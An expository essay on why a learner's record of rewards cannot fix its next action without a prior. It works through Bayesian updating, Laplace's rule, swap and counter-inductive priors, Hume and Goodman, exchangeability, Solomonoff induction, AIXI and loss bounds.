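# Why observed rewards do not settle the next action without a prior

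## What a prior is and how a learner uses it to choose

In Bayesian decision theory, a prior is the set of weights that a learner gives, before seeing any data, to the different ways the world might be. As data arrive, the learner revises the weights by a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem, and then takes the action that looks best under the revised weights. Statisticians, philosophers of induction and researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of learning from rewards by trial and error) all use this scheme, but they disagree about where the prior should come from.

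Suppose a learner has taken action A a hundred times and been rewarded every time, and has taken action B a hundred times and been punished every time. Almost anybody would take A next, but the record alone does not support that choice. It covers steps 1 to 200, and it fits a world where the pattern reverses at step 201 just as well as a world where the pattern continues. The choice therefore depends on the weights the learner first gave those two worlds.

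### The cycle of action and reward

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sets up the problem as a cycle. At each time step t, the learner takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward r_t. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands and the observations camera images, while the reward might come from a human supervisor.

Three definitions do most of the work:

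- A **history** is the record so far of actions, observations and rewards.
- A **policy** is a rule that says which action to take after each possible history.
- An **environment** is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the actions taken and what has happened so far.

The last definition is very broad. An environment may depend on the whole history, so "A gives a reward for the first 200 steps and never again" counts as an environment, as does "A always gives a reward". Multi-armed bandits, named after a row of slot machines, are a much simpler class, in which there are no observations and each action has a fixed probability of reward. A learner that knew it faced a bandit could ignore the possibility that A stops giving rewards at step 201. But a learner that rules out every other kind of environment in advance already has a strong prior.

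Leike keeps all rewards between 0 and 1, so a punishment is a reward of 0. Because the interaction may go on forever, the plain sum of future rewards may be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies the reward at step k by a weight γ_k, with weights chosen to have a finite sum. In the most common scheme, each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before. With a fraction of 0.9, the next 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the remaining weight, so later rewards hardly matter.

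The value of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h is then

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γ_t) · E[ γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + γ_(t+2) r_(t+2) + … | h ]

The formula averages the total discounted reward over every way things could go from here if the learner follows π in ν, weighting each by its probability (E stands for this average). It then divides by Γ_t, the sum of the discount weights from step t onwards, which keeps the value between 0 and 1. A policy that will collect the full reward at every future step has value 1.

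A learner that knew its environment could compute the value of each policy and follow the best one without a prior, though the computation might be enormous. The learner needs a prior because it doesn't know which environment it is in.

### Updating the weights

Suppose a learner can pull a lever and considers only two possible environments. Each pull pays 1 with probability 0.8 in the "generous" environment and 0.4 in the "stingy" one, and otherwise pays nothing. Before pulling, the learner gives generous a weight of 0.25 and stingy a weight of 0.75. These weights are its prior. Its first pull pays 1.

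Using Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of the observed outcome in that environment, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The products are 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 and 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. Their sum is 0.50, so the new weights are 0.40 and 0.60. The learner pulls again and the lever pays again, which gives products of 0.32 and 0.24 and new weights of about 0.57 and 0.43.

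| | Weight on generous | Weight on stingy | Probability that the next pull pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any pull | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| After one payment | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| After two payments | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The revised weights are the posterior. The last column comes from the Bayesian mixture, the average of the environments' predictions, weighted by the prior at first and by the posterior once there are data. If w(ν) is the prior weight of an environment ν, and ν(h) is the probability of the observations and rewards in h given the actions in h, then the mixture ξ and the posterior are

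ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν(h)  and  w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h),

where the sum runs over all the environments that the learner considers.

Under this rule, an environment that starts with weight zero keeps weight zero, whatever happens. If two environments gave the data the same probability, the update multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same as in the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this preservation of ratios as the essence of the rule. It is also intuitive, since evidence that two hypotheses predicted equally well gives no reason to shift belief from one to the other.

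### From weights to an action

Under the mixture, the value of a policy is the average of its values in the separate environments, with the posterior weights:

V(π, ξ, h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν, h)

The learner follows a policy that maximizes this sum. The prior w(ν) is a factor in w(ν | h), which depends on the record only through the probabilities ν(h).

Suppose the learner with the lever can instead take a sure payment of 0.5, and cares only about the next step. After two payments it expects 0.63 from the lever, so it pulls. A second learner has seen the same two payments but started with weights of 0.01 on generous and 0.99 on stingy. Its posterior weight on generous is about 0.04, so it expects about 0.42 from the lever and takes the sure payment. Both learners have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same record. Their estimates would converge if both kept pulling the lever.

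A learner who cares about later steps must also account for the information an action can bring. Suppose one of two levers always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, with equal prior weight on each arrangement. The first pull has an expected reward of 0.5, but it reveals which lever is which, so the learner can collect 1 at every later step. With the discount fraction of 0.9, the value of this policy is 0.95. This calculation already accounts for exploration, which means taking an action for what it will reveal as well as for its expected reward. A Bayesian learner explores whenever, by its own weights, the expected gain in later rewards outweighs the immediate reward it gives up, but it may still explore too little.

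Leike points out that if discounting is consistent over time (the reward at step k carries the same weight whenever the learner considers it), choosing afresh after each update leads to the same behaviour as choosing a whole policy before the first step. So, apart from ties, the prior fixes in advance what the learner will do after every possible history, and the record only determines which of those histories has occurred.

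### Weights from program length

The examples so far had two environments with made-up weights. The best-known proposal for assigning weights to a very large class of environments in a principled way uses the lengths of computer programs.

A universal machine, or universal Turing machine, is a computer that can run every program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine print x and stop. A million zeros have low complexity, since a short program can print a zero a million times. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because no program much shorter than the full list will print them. An environment's complexity is the complexity of its number in a numbered list of all the environments in the class.

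*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines a universal prior as one that gives a weight above zero to every environment in a very broad computable class (roughly, all those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below), with weights that sum to at most 1. The standard weight is 2^(-K), where K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1024, and each additional bit halves the weight. This prior gives more weight to simpler explanations, in the spirit of Ockham's razor, but rules out none in the class. The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine, since programs that are short on one machine may be long on another. Changing the machine changes an environment's complexity by at most a constant.

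**Solomonoff induction**, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts a sequence using a universal prior. A universal machine reads coin flips as its program, and the prior probability M(x) of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Since a particular program of n bits has probability 2^(-n), strings with short programs get most of the weight. To predict the next bit after x, the learner compares M(x0) with M(x1). Leike notes that this is equivalent to a Bayesian mixture with weights 2^(-K). No program can compute M exactly, so the method serves as an ideal standard rather than a practical tool. The learner only observes and predicts the sequence, without taking actions.

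**AIXI** extends the idea to a learner that acts. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) took the ordinary calculation of the best policy in a known environment and replaced that environment with the universal mixture. For each available action, AIXI averages over the possible next observations and rewards, assumes the best available action after each of them, averages again, and so on into the future. It then takes the action with the highest total. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) summarize the AIXI policy as maximizing the expected discounted sum of rewards. AIXI is also uncomputable. Hutter presented the theory as "parameter-free", assuming only that the environment follows some computable distribution. But the universal machine is still a free choice, and Leike and Hutter later concluded that this makes AIXI a relative theory.

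### What "subjective" means

Many Bayesians would say that the search for the right first weights is misguided. The view goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, summarises it like this: rationality demands that degrees of belief be coherent and that they change by Bayes' rule, but it puts no constraint on the starting point. The prior expresses the learner's inductive assumptions, and nobody can justify those in any absolute sense. (Not everyone in this camp accepts the whole package. Sterkenburg mentions that the philosopher Colin Howson did not count updating by Bayes' rule as a core principle.)

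Coherence here means obeying the laws of probability, and the classic argument for it uses bets. Someone who is 75 per cent confident that it will rain and 30 per cent confident that it won't, and who bets accordingly, will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it stays dry. The two tickets cost $105 and return $100 whatever the weather, so this person is certain to lose $5. Probabilities that sum to 1 avoid this kind of sure loss.

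But many different priors are coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a researcher who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, and wonders about the next one. The evidence rules out every possibility in which one of the hundred was not black. The next raven is black in some of the remaining possibilities and not in others, and these keep the relative weights they had before the researcher saw any ravens. Many priors would make the researcher more confident that the next raven will be black, but a researcher with a counter-inductive prior would coherently become less confident from the same evidence, using the same rule.

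"Subjective" here means that two people with different coherent priors can look at the same evidence, draw different conclusions, and both satisfy every rule of the theory. Their beliefs are still not a matter of mood, and data can change them. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) called statisticians who hold this view "personalistic". Objective Bayesians want further rules, such as spreading belief evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. The weights 2^(-K) are another attempt to say something general about where a learner should start.

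### Actions already tried and actions never tried

A prior can settle a choice in two quite different places, and it is easy to run them together.

One use of a prior is to extrapolate. The learner has taken an action many times, knows what followed, and must judge whether the same will follow again. Each time it takes the action it gets more data, which can correct a bad initial guess. Leike proves that if the prior gives the true environment any positive weight, then with probability 1 the value a Bayesian learner expects from its own policy converges to that policy's true value. This result is on-policy, meaning that it covers what happens when the learner follows its own policy. It does not limit how long convergence can take. After any finite record, a prior with enough weight on a change of pattern can still outweigh everything the learner has seen.

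The prior also matters when the learner judges actions it has never taken. Suppose it considers two environments in which lever A pays 0.5 at every pull. Lever C pays 1 in the first environment, which has a prior weight of 0.3, and 0 in the second, which has a weight of 0.7. The learner pulls A a million times. That record is equally probable in both environments, so the weights are still 0.3 and 0.7, and the learner's opinion of C has not changed. Leike's convergence theorem still holds, because the learner is right about the value of pulling A, but the theorem does not cover the value of pulling C.

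A learner can use past rewards to judge an untried action if its prior connects that action to the ones it has tried. For example, someone who believes that all the slot machines in a casino come from the same factory will learn about the tenth machine by playing the first nine. That belief is part of the prior, and a learner without it would learn nothing about the tenth machine from the first nine.

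In the record of a hundred rewards and a hundred punishments, the learner has tried both actions equally often. If two Bayesian learners who care only about the next reward still disagree about what to do at step 201, they disagree about how to extrapolate from that record.

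## One action rewarded a hundred times, another punished a hundred times

Action A has been rewarded all 100 times it was taken, and action B has been punished all 100 times. For simplicity, a reward counts as 1 and a punishment as 0, and the learner cares only about step 201. A fixed timetable chose the first 200 actions, so the learner's preferences did not affect the record. The learner might have any of four coherent priors. Under two of them, A is the better choice. Under the third, B is certain to be rewarded, and under the fourth, the record does not change what the learner expects at step 201.

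### Success rates that never change

The most familiar prior treats each action as a biased coin. A has some fixed probability θ of paying, B has another, and the learner knows neither. Before any data it spreads its weight evenly over all values from 0 to 1, separately for each action. For a given θ, a run of 100 rewards has probability θ^100, so Bayes' rule multiplies the flat prior by θ^100, which pushes nearly all the weight up against θ = 1. The probability that A pays again is the average of θ under the new weights (the integrals run from 0 to 1):

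∫ θ^101 dθ / ∫ θ^100 dθ = (1/102) / (1/101) = 101/102 ≈ 0.990

The same calculation for B gives 1/102, or about 0.0098, so the learner takes A.

In general, after s successes in n trials, this prior gives the next success a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, illustrates it with an urn of black and white balls. After 90 white balls in 100 draws, the chance that the next ball is white is 0.89. Even after 100 white balls in 100 draws, there is still about a one per cent chance that the next is black.

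Thomas Bayes liked a flat prior because it makes every possible count of white balls equally probable before the drawing starts. Laplace appealed to the principle of indifference, under which hypotheses get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. But as Henderson explains, there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities, and different ways give conflicting answers. In the two-action record, a learner that is indifferent among success rates gives A a 101/102 chance of reward. If it is instead indifferent among all possible sequences of rewards and punishments, it treats every outcome as a fair coin toss. It never learns from the outcomes, so at step 201 it still gives each action a one-half chance, as it did at step 1.

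### A swap at step 201

Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, both deterministic. Under "nothing changes", A is always rewarded and B never is. Under "swap at 201", the same is true through step 200, but from step 201 onwards B is always rewarded and A never is.

Both hypotheses give the record a probability of 1, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their weights, and the swap hypothesis keeps its initial weight s. The learner expects a reward of 1 − s from A and s from B, and it chooses B if s is greater than one half. A longer record wouldn't help, because after a million steps the learner could face the same pair of hypotheses with the swap at step 1,000,001.

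Exploration can't settle the choice either. Either action at step 201 will reveal which hypothesis is true, so even a learner that cared about later steps would have no reason to prefer one action for the information it gives.

In *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference*, the economists Gilboa and Samuelson (2011) show how general the problem is. In their first example, the rule "double each time" and the polynomial −n⁴/3 + 7n³/2 − 73n²/6 + 18n − 8 both fit the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 perfectly, but the rule predicts 16 next and the polynomial predicts 7. They then consider an agent that must predict an endless sequence of 0s and 1s using a countable set of deterministic theories, rich enough that every finite record has a theory that fits it. An agent that judges theories only by fit, and chooses evenhandedly among those that fit best, is right half the time in the long run, which is no better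 than guessing. This is because at every step some of the theories that fit equally well predict 0 and others predict 1.

A ranking of theories fixed before the data arrive solves the agent's problem in the long run. If each theory has only finitely many others ranked level with it or above it, an agent that always uses the best-ranked theory that still fits the data will eventually reach the truth or something indistinguishable from it, and will predict correctly from then on. A prior that gives every theory some weight supplies such a ranking, and Gilboa and Samuelson find that a wide variety of rankings will work. But an agent that ranks the swap first will still act on it at step 201, and will drop it only afterwards.

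The rule "stick with what has worked" doesn't settle whether the learner should keep taking A or follow the theory "A until step 200, then B", because both have worked so far. Gilboa and Samuelson examine a version of this rule in which the agent keeps its current theory until the data refute it. They count this inertia as subjective too, because the data don't determine which theory the agent holds. Inertia is not always enough, either. They describe an agent that keeps each theory until it fails but whose method of picking replacements never selects the true one, and this agent also does no better than chance.

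### Tickets that run out

Under the third prior, the learner is certain that each action has its own urn, which starts with 100 reward tickets and 100 punishment tickets. Each time the learner takes an action, it draws a ticket at random from that action's urn, without replacement. After 100 rewards from A and 100 punishments from B, only punishments remain in A's urn and only rewards in B's. The learner therefore takes B at step 201, certain of a reward.

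This prior is counter-inductive, meaning that the longer a run of one outcome, the more likely the opposite outcome becomes. The learner gives A a one-half chance of being rewarded at first, a one-third chance after 50 rewards, and only a 1 in 101 chance just before the hundredth. If it had chosen its own actions in the same world, it would have switched to B after a single reward from A. Each punishment would then have made it more confident that B was about to be rewarded, so it would have taken B a hundred times in a row and been punished every time.

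Unlike the swap, though, the tickets prior fits the record very badly. There are C(200,100), or about 9 × 10^58, equally likely ways to arrange the 100 rewards among the 200 draws from a full urn. Only one begins with 100 rewards, and only one begins with 100 punishments, so each observed run had a probability of about 1.1 × 10^-59. With unknown fixed success rates and a flat prior, each run had a probability of 1/101. The two runs together are therefore about 8 × 10^113 times as probable under fixed rates as under tickets. A learner who began with a weight of only 10^-100 on fixed rates, and the rest on tickets, would now give odds of roughly 80 trillion to 1 in favour of fixed rates.

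This works only if the learner gave some weight to a rival hypothesis. If it considered only tickets, it would still have to give them all its weight after the record, however improbable the record was. Its update would fail only if B didn't pay at step 201, because that outcome has probability zero under the tickets prior and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Inductive Bias* (2007) gives a smaller example of the same contrast. A person draws three balls, all red, from an urn of ten, without putting them back. If the person knows that the urn started with five red and five white balls, the chance that the next is red falls to 2/7. If the urn-maker picked a number at random between 0 and 1 and used it as the probability of red for each ball, the chance rises to 4/5. If a monkey filled the urn, choosing red with a probability of 1/4 each time, the chance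 stays at 1/4 whatever the person draws.

In the first two cases the person starts by giving red a chance of one half, but the two priors are different. The sequel, *Priors as Mathematical Objects* (2007), is mainly about why. Yudkowsky argues that a prior assigns a probability to every whole sequence of draws, so it fixes how the person will respond to each ball as well as the opening guess. Under Laplace's rule, for example, the sequence red, white, white, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/60. A complete table for ten draws has 1,024 entries. A table for the 200 steps of the two-action record, with the actions fixed, would have about 1.6 × 10^60. Fixed rates and tickets both give each action an even chance at step 1, but their disagreement at step 201 was already in their tables.

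### A swap at some unknown step

The learner with two hypotheses singled out step 201 in advance. A learner with a less unusual prior might allow for a swap at any step. Suppose it puts half its weight on "never swaps" and spreads the other half over the possible swap steps, with weight ½ · 1/(n(n + 1)) on a swap at step n. This gives 1/4 to a swap at step 1, 1/12 to step 2, 1/24 to step 3, and so on. Since 1/(n(n + 1)) equals 1/n − 1/(n + 1), the terms cancel in pairs and the swap weights sum to one half.

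The record rules out every swap at or before step 200. Swaps from step 201 onwards had a total weight of ½ · 1/201, and "never" still has its ½. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives "never" a posterior weight of 201/202. The probability of a swap at step 201 in particular is

[½ · 1/(201 · 202)] / [½ · (1 + 1/201)] = 1/202² ≈ 0.000025

and the learner takes A with great confidence.

| Prior | Chance that A pays at step 201 | Chance that B pays at step 201 | Probability of the record, given the actions |
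|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown fixed rates | 0.990 | 0.0098 | 1/10,201 |
| Nothing changes, or a swap at 201 (weight s) | 1 − s | s | 1 |
| Tickets | 0 | 1 | about 1.2 × 10^-118 |
| Never swaps, or a swap at an unknown step | 0.999975 | 0.000025 | about 0.50 |

A learner who is unsure which of these priors to use can mix them, giving each a weight and updating the weights on the record, as *Priors as Mathematical Objects* recommends for the urn. The last column shows how the record affects the mixture. The record leaves almost no weight on tickets. It can't separate the two hypotheses in the second row, because it is equally probable under both.

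The prior limits how often a learner can expect a swap and be wrong. Since the prior weights sum to 1, at most one step can have more than half of the total. A learner could still expect a swap at every step, for instance by always giving a 0.6 chance to a swap at the next step if none has come so far. That is coherent, but it gives "never swaps" a weight of zero and 200 steps without a swap a probability of about 3 × 10^-80.

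If the learner gives "never swaps" any positive weight w, it can't keep expecting a swap forever. Each time it considers a swap more likely than not, the probability it initially assigned to getting past that point without one falls by more than half. That probability can't drop below w, so if no swap ever comes, the learner expects a swap fewer than log₂(1/w) times. With a weight of one in a thousand on "never swaps", that is at most nine times. Sequence prediction has more general limits of this kind. Gilboa and Samuelson give an example of what happens without this protection. Their agent ranks theories by how early they predict a 1, but it sees only 0s. Infinitely many theories rank above the true one, so the agent predicts 1 at every step and is always wrong.

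A learner who keeps expecting the rewards to change makes another wrong prediction each time they don't, but one who expects a change only at a particular future step makes no wrong predictions before that step.

### Hume, Goodman and the order of outcomes

The swap at step 201 is a numerical version of a doubt Hume raised in 1748. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, part of his *Enquiry*, he asks what reasoning leads from "this bread has nourished me" to "the next such bread will nourish me". He allows two kinds of argument. A demonstrative argument, like a proof in geometry, can't support the inference, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. For example, snow could fall from the clouds and taste of salt. An argument from experience can't support it either, because every such argument already relies on the assumption that the future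 will be like the past.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Leibniz noticed part of this in 1670. He thought we need the principle that like causes have like effects to conclude that all fire burns, and that supporting this principle by induction would require further principles without end. He believed reason could supply the principle, but Hume denied this and attributed the inference to custom.

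Hume accepted such inferences in practice ("As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point") and was not recommending that anyone take B. But as a philosopher, he still wanted to know the foundation of the inference. He also raised a narrower puzzle: by what reasoning do we draw from a hundred instances a conclusion we don't draw from one, when the hundred are no different from the one?

Under Laplace's rule, one reward from A raises the chance of another to 2/3, and a hundred raise it to 101/102. This growth in confidence comes from the rule's flat prior. With the fair-coin prior, the chance stays at one half throughout, and with the tickets prior, it falls from 99/199 after one reward to zero after a hundred. A prior can describe the process Hume was asking about in the narrower puzzle, but it does not answer his main question.

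The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a sharper version of this problem in 1955, using an example that Henderson describes. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first observed before a time t, or if it is blue and not observed before t. Every emerald observed before t has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit those observations equally well, but they imply different colours for an emerald first observed after t. So "expect the future to resemble the past" isn't a complete rule unless it specifies in which respects.

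The same trick works on the record. We can call an outcome "plus" if it is a reward up to and including step 200 or a punishment after it, and "minus" if it is the reverse. A has then given 100 pluses and B has given 100 minuses. Someone who expects more of the same now expects A to give another plus, which at step 201 is a punishment. The swap hypothesis becomes "A always gives plus", and "nothing changes" now seems to need a special date. I think almost everyone would agree that "reward" is a natural word and "plus" an artificial one, but the 200 outcomes don't show this, since both vocabularies describe them equally well.

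Bruno de Finetti's idea of exchangeability makes explicit what the ordinary reasoner assumes. A learner considers a sequence of outcomes exchangeable if they think the order of the outcomes makes no difference to their probability, so that three rewards followed by a punishment are exactly as probable as a punishment followed by three rewards. De Finetti proved that a learner who judges an infinite sequence this way must treat it as if each outcome came independently from a coin of fixed but unknown bias, with some prior over the bias. Henderson notes that exchangeability is a natural way to formalize Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future.

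Exchangeability makes frequencies informative. If A's outcomes form an infinite exchangeable sequence with long-run reward rate θ, the chance of another reward after n rewards in a row is the average of θ^(n+1) divided by the average of θ^n. This ratio never falls as n grows, whatever the prior over θ, which rules out counter-induction. The tickets prior allows counter-induction only because its urns are finite, so that the order of the 200 draws makes no difference but the sequence cannot continue beyond them. The swap prior violates exchangeability because it allows a hundred rewards from A followed by a failure, but not a failure followed by a hundred rewards.

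Even so, exchangeability doesn't guarantee that the learner takes A. Suppose a learner is certain that A is rewarded half the time and B nine times out of ten. The order of outcomes is irrelevant to this learner, but it will take B however many times B has been punished. For the outcomes to change its choice, it also needs to be open to other success rates.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped to build an inductive logic from general conditions of this sort, and arrived at a family of rules. When there are two possible outcomes, these rules give the next success a probability of (s + k)/(n + 2k), where k is any positive number. Laplace's rule is the case k = 1. A larger k makes the learner slower to move away from one half. After A's hundred rewards, the probability of another is 0.999 with k = 0.1, 0.667 with k = 100 and 0.524 with k = 1,000.

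All these rules favour A over B. They can still lead to different choices if there is a third option, such as a sure payment of 0.6, which a learner prefers to A if its k is above 200. Nothing in the record fixes k. (Hilary Putnam's objection to Carnap's programme, which Sterkenburg discusses, was a different one, about computability.)

### Can a counter-inductive learner defend its rule?

An inductive reasoner may defend induction by pointing to its good track record. The philosopher Wesley Salmon replied in 1963 that a counter-inductive reasoner can make a matching argument. In Henderson's version, it is roughly that most counter-inductive arguments have failed so far, so, by counter-induction, many of them will succeed. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines asking such creatures why they keep using priors that never seem to work,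 and they answer that it's because doing so has never worked for them before.

Defenders of the inductive argument tend to concede the point but deny that it matters. David Papineau accepts that the argument can't persuade a sceptic or a counter-inductivist, but values it as a check that our beliefs about induction are consistent with our use of it. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that people should examine their assumptions as hard as they can, but that they have only their present minds to do it with. He adds that natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains with anti-inductive priors. That seems right as biology, but it is a conclusion from past evidence, so it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already learn from the past in the usual way.

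The ticket arithmetic suggests that counter-induction is harder to defend than the joke implies. The learner can keep its rule after this record only if it nearly ruled out fixed success rates from the start, giving them a weight below about 1.2 × 10^-114. With any more weight on them, updating on the record would make it abandon the rule. But a more careful opponent of induction doesn't need the ticket model. It can hold that A is rewarded and B is punished up to step 200 and that the reverse is true afterwards, which is consistent with the whole record.

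### Is the swap contrived?

Calling the swap at step 201 contrived means saying that it deserved little weight before the data, and a learner needs a prior to say that. Someone has obviously chosen the step to fall just after the data end, and a hypothesis invented after seeing the record shouldn't get the same weight as one that was always a serious candidate. Under the prior with an unknown swap step, for instance, a swap at step 201 began with a weight of 1/81,204.

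How low the prior probability of a swap must be for a learner to choose A depends on the alternative hypotheses. If the only alternative is that nothing changes, anything below one half is low enough. If the only alternative is that each action has an unknown fixed reward rate, with flat priors on both rates, a learner will choose B even if its prior probability for the swap was as low as 1 in 10,400, because the record has a probability of 1 under the swap and only 1/10,201 under fixed rates. An ordinary reasoner avoids choosing B less by giving the swap a low prior probability than by giving a decent one to the simple hypothesis that A is always rewarded and B never is, which the record supports just as strongly as the swap.

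One could try to defend the low weight on general grounds. The philosopher John Foster held that a law restricted to a particular period is more mysterious than one that holds at all times, and therefore a worse explanation. Henderson presents this as a reply to the objection that a law covering only the observed period would explain the observations equally well. Foster's view is reasonable, but it is a reason to prefer one hypothesis before looking at the data, so it supports a particular prior and doesn't show how to do without one.

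It is sometimes reasonable to expect a change on a particular date. Henderson mentions a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far, which is no reason to expect the same of the next one. Some towns allow parking on one side of a street in the first half of the month and on the other side in the second half. A driver who knows this, and who has parked on the permitted side for a fortnight without a fine, moves the car on the right day. Another driver with the same parking record, who has never heard of the rule, leaves the car where it is. They act differently because they had different beliefs before the record began.

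Most of that belief came from earlier experience, such as reading a road sign. Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha and John Norton have each argued that inductive inferences rest on many specific assumptions like this, rather than on a single principle of uniformity. If so, Hume's circle becomes a regress, in which each assumption rests on earlier evidence and a further assumption. Norton thinks the regress ends harmlessly, while Sober thinks the sceptical conclusion still largely holds.

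A more modest view is that the prior works like a premise. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare it to the axioms a mathematician adds to pure logic to prove something about a particular subject. Bayes' rule then corresponds to the rule of inference, and the posterior to the theorem. Colin Howson similarly held that inductive reasoning is justified to the extent that it is sound, given suitable premises. On this account, the learner who takes B because it expected a swap has made no error of reasoning.

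Not everyone accepts this. Schwarz points out in *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors* that, on some priors, all the evidence a person now has strongly indicates that John McCain beat Barack Obama in the 2008 election. A strict subjectivist has to allow any such prior that is coherent. Most people would say that anyone who reasoned from one had gone badly wrong, even if they couldn't say which rule that person had broken.

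## Predicting a sequence without acting on it

A strange prior does the least harm when the learner only predicts. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 10 per cent chance still sees whether it rains and can learn from the result.

The two-action record fits this setting if the timetable that set the first 200 actions also sets the later ones. Suppose it alternates between the two actions, starting with A. With 1 for a reward and 0 for a punishment, the record becomes the 200-bit string 1010…10. The action at step 201 is A again, and the learner only has to give a probability that the next bit is 1. The bit will be 1 if nothing changes and 0 if the two actions swap outcomes at step 201.

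### A limit on total loss

Log loss is a standard way to score predictions. A learner that gave probability p to the bit that arrived loses log₂(1/p) bits. It loses nothing if p was 1, one bit if p was 1/2, and ten bits if p was 1/1024. The product of the probabilities the learner gave to each bit in turn is the probability it gave to the whole string at the start, so its total loss on a string x is log₂(1/ξ(x)), where ξ is the learner's Bayesian mixture.

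Suppose the mixture gives weight w to some predictor ν. Since ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w · ν(x),

ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x).

This property is called dominance. Taking logarithms gives

log₂(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/ν(x)) + log₂(1/w).

The mixture's total loss can therefore exceed ν's by at most −log₂ w bits, however long the sequence is. The bound holds for every sequence and every predictor in the mixture, so it requires no assumption about where the data come from.

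Suppose the data follow a deterministic rule to which the learner gave a weight of 2^-20, about one in a million. The rule has zero loss, so the learner can lose at most 20 bits in total. Each time the learner gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most 20 times. Similarly, it can give the true bit a probability of 0.9 or less at most 131 times, and 0.99 or less at most 1,379 times. The earlier limit on how often a learner can wrongly expect a swap is a special case of this bound.

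*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) bounds a learner's prediction error when the data are random. The error at each step is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the learner's probabilities and the square roots of the true ones. The expected total error over all steps is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight the learner gives to the true distribution. For a weight of 2^-20, the bound is about 13.9. A learner that assigns probability 0.5 to an outcome when the true probability is 0.8 has an error of about 0.10, so the expected number of steps with an error that large is at most about 135.

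These limits restrict the totals but not when the errors occur. A learner could predict perfectly for a million steps and then make all 20 of its bad predictions in a row.

### When opinions merge

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if every event with positive true probability also has positive probability for the learner, then, with true probability 1, the learner's probabilities for all future events converge to the true ones. These include events that concern the whole future, such as "A will pay every time from now on". A mixture meets the condition for every environment to which it gives positive weight.

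The theorem also applies to two learners who watch the same data. If they agree about which events have probability zero, each is certain that their opinions will merge. Without that agreement, they can't both be certain of this. For example, if one is sure that a coin lands heads half the time and the other is sure that it lands heads nine times in ten, their opinions will never merge, because each gives probability zero to the long-run frequency that the other expects.

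Some familiar priors fail the condition even for ordinary hypotheses. Under the flat prior behind Laplace's rule, the hypothesis that A always gives a reward has probability zero, because it is a single point on a continuous line. Hutter calculates that after 100 rewards, the chance that the next 100 are all rewards is 101/201, or about one half. The chance that the next 10,000 are all rewards is about 1 per cent, and the chance that A keeps giving rewards forever is zero, however long the run has been.

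His remedy is to put half the weight on "always pays" and spread the other half evenly over all success rates. After 100 rewards, the learner then gives "always pays" a probability of 101/102, and the chance of a failure at the next step is 1/102², compared with 1/102 when all the weight is spread evenly. But other success rates, such as 1/2 and 1/6, should also get some weight of their own, since coins and dice may be fair. Giving such a weight to every success rate that a program can compute leads back to the weights 2^(-K).

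### Changing the machine

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of universal machine can change Kolmogorov complexity. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

Since U can run every program, some program on U is an interpreter for V. Putting that interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x makes a program for x on U, so x's complexity on U exceeds its complexity on V by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter, which depends on the machines but not on x.

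The interpreter also ensures that each of the two universal priors gives every string at least 2^(-c) times the probability the other gives it. By the argument for mixtures, a learner that uses U loses at most c bits more than one that uses V on any sequence. The two priors therefore agree about which events have probability zero, so the merging theorem applies.

Defenders of Solomonoff induction rely heavily on this result. Hutter argues that the constant is reasonably sized for natural machines. He counts 100 and perhaps even 2^30 (about a billion) as reasonable, but not 2^500. A billion bits is negligible over an endless sequence, but the two-action record has only 200 bits.

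Sterkenburg points out that it matters whether the machines or the sequence are chosen first. Suppose we fix two machines, then let the sequence grow, and the two priors' probabilities for it differ by a factor of 2^1000. That is a factor of 32 per step over 200 steps, but only 1.0007 per step over a million. If we instead choose the machines after seeing the sequence, the ratio between the two probabilities can be anything.

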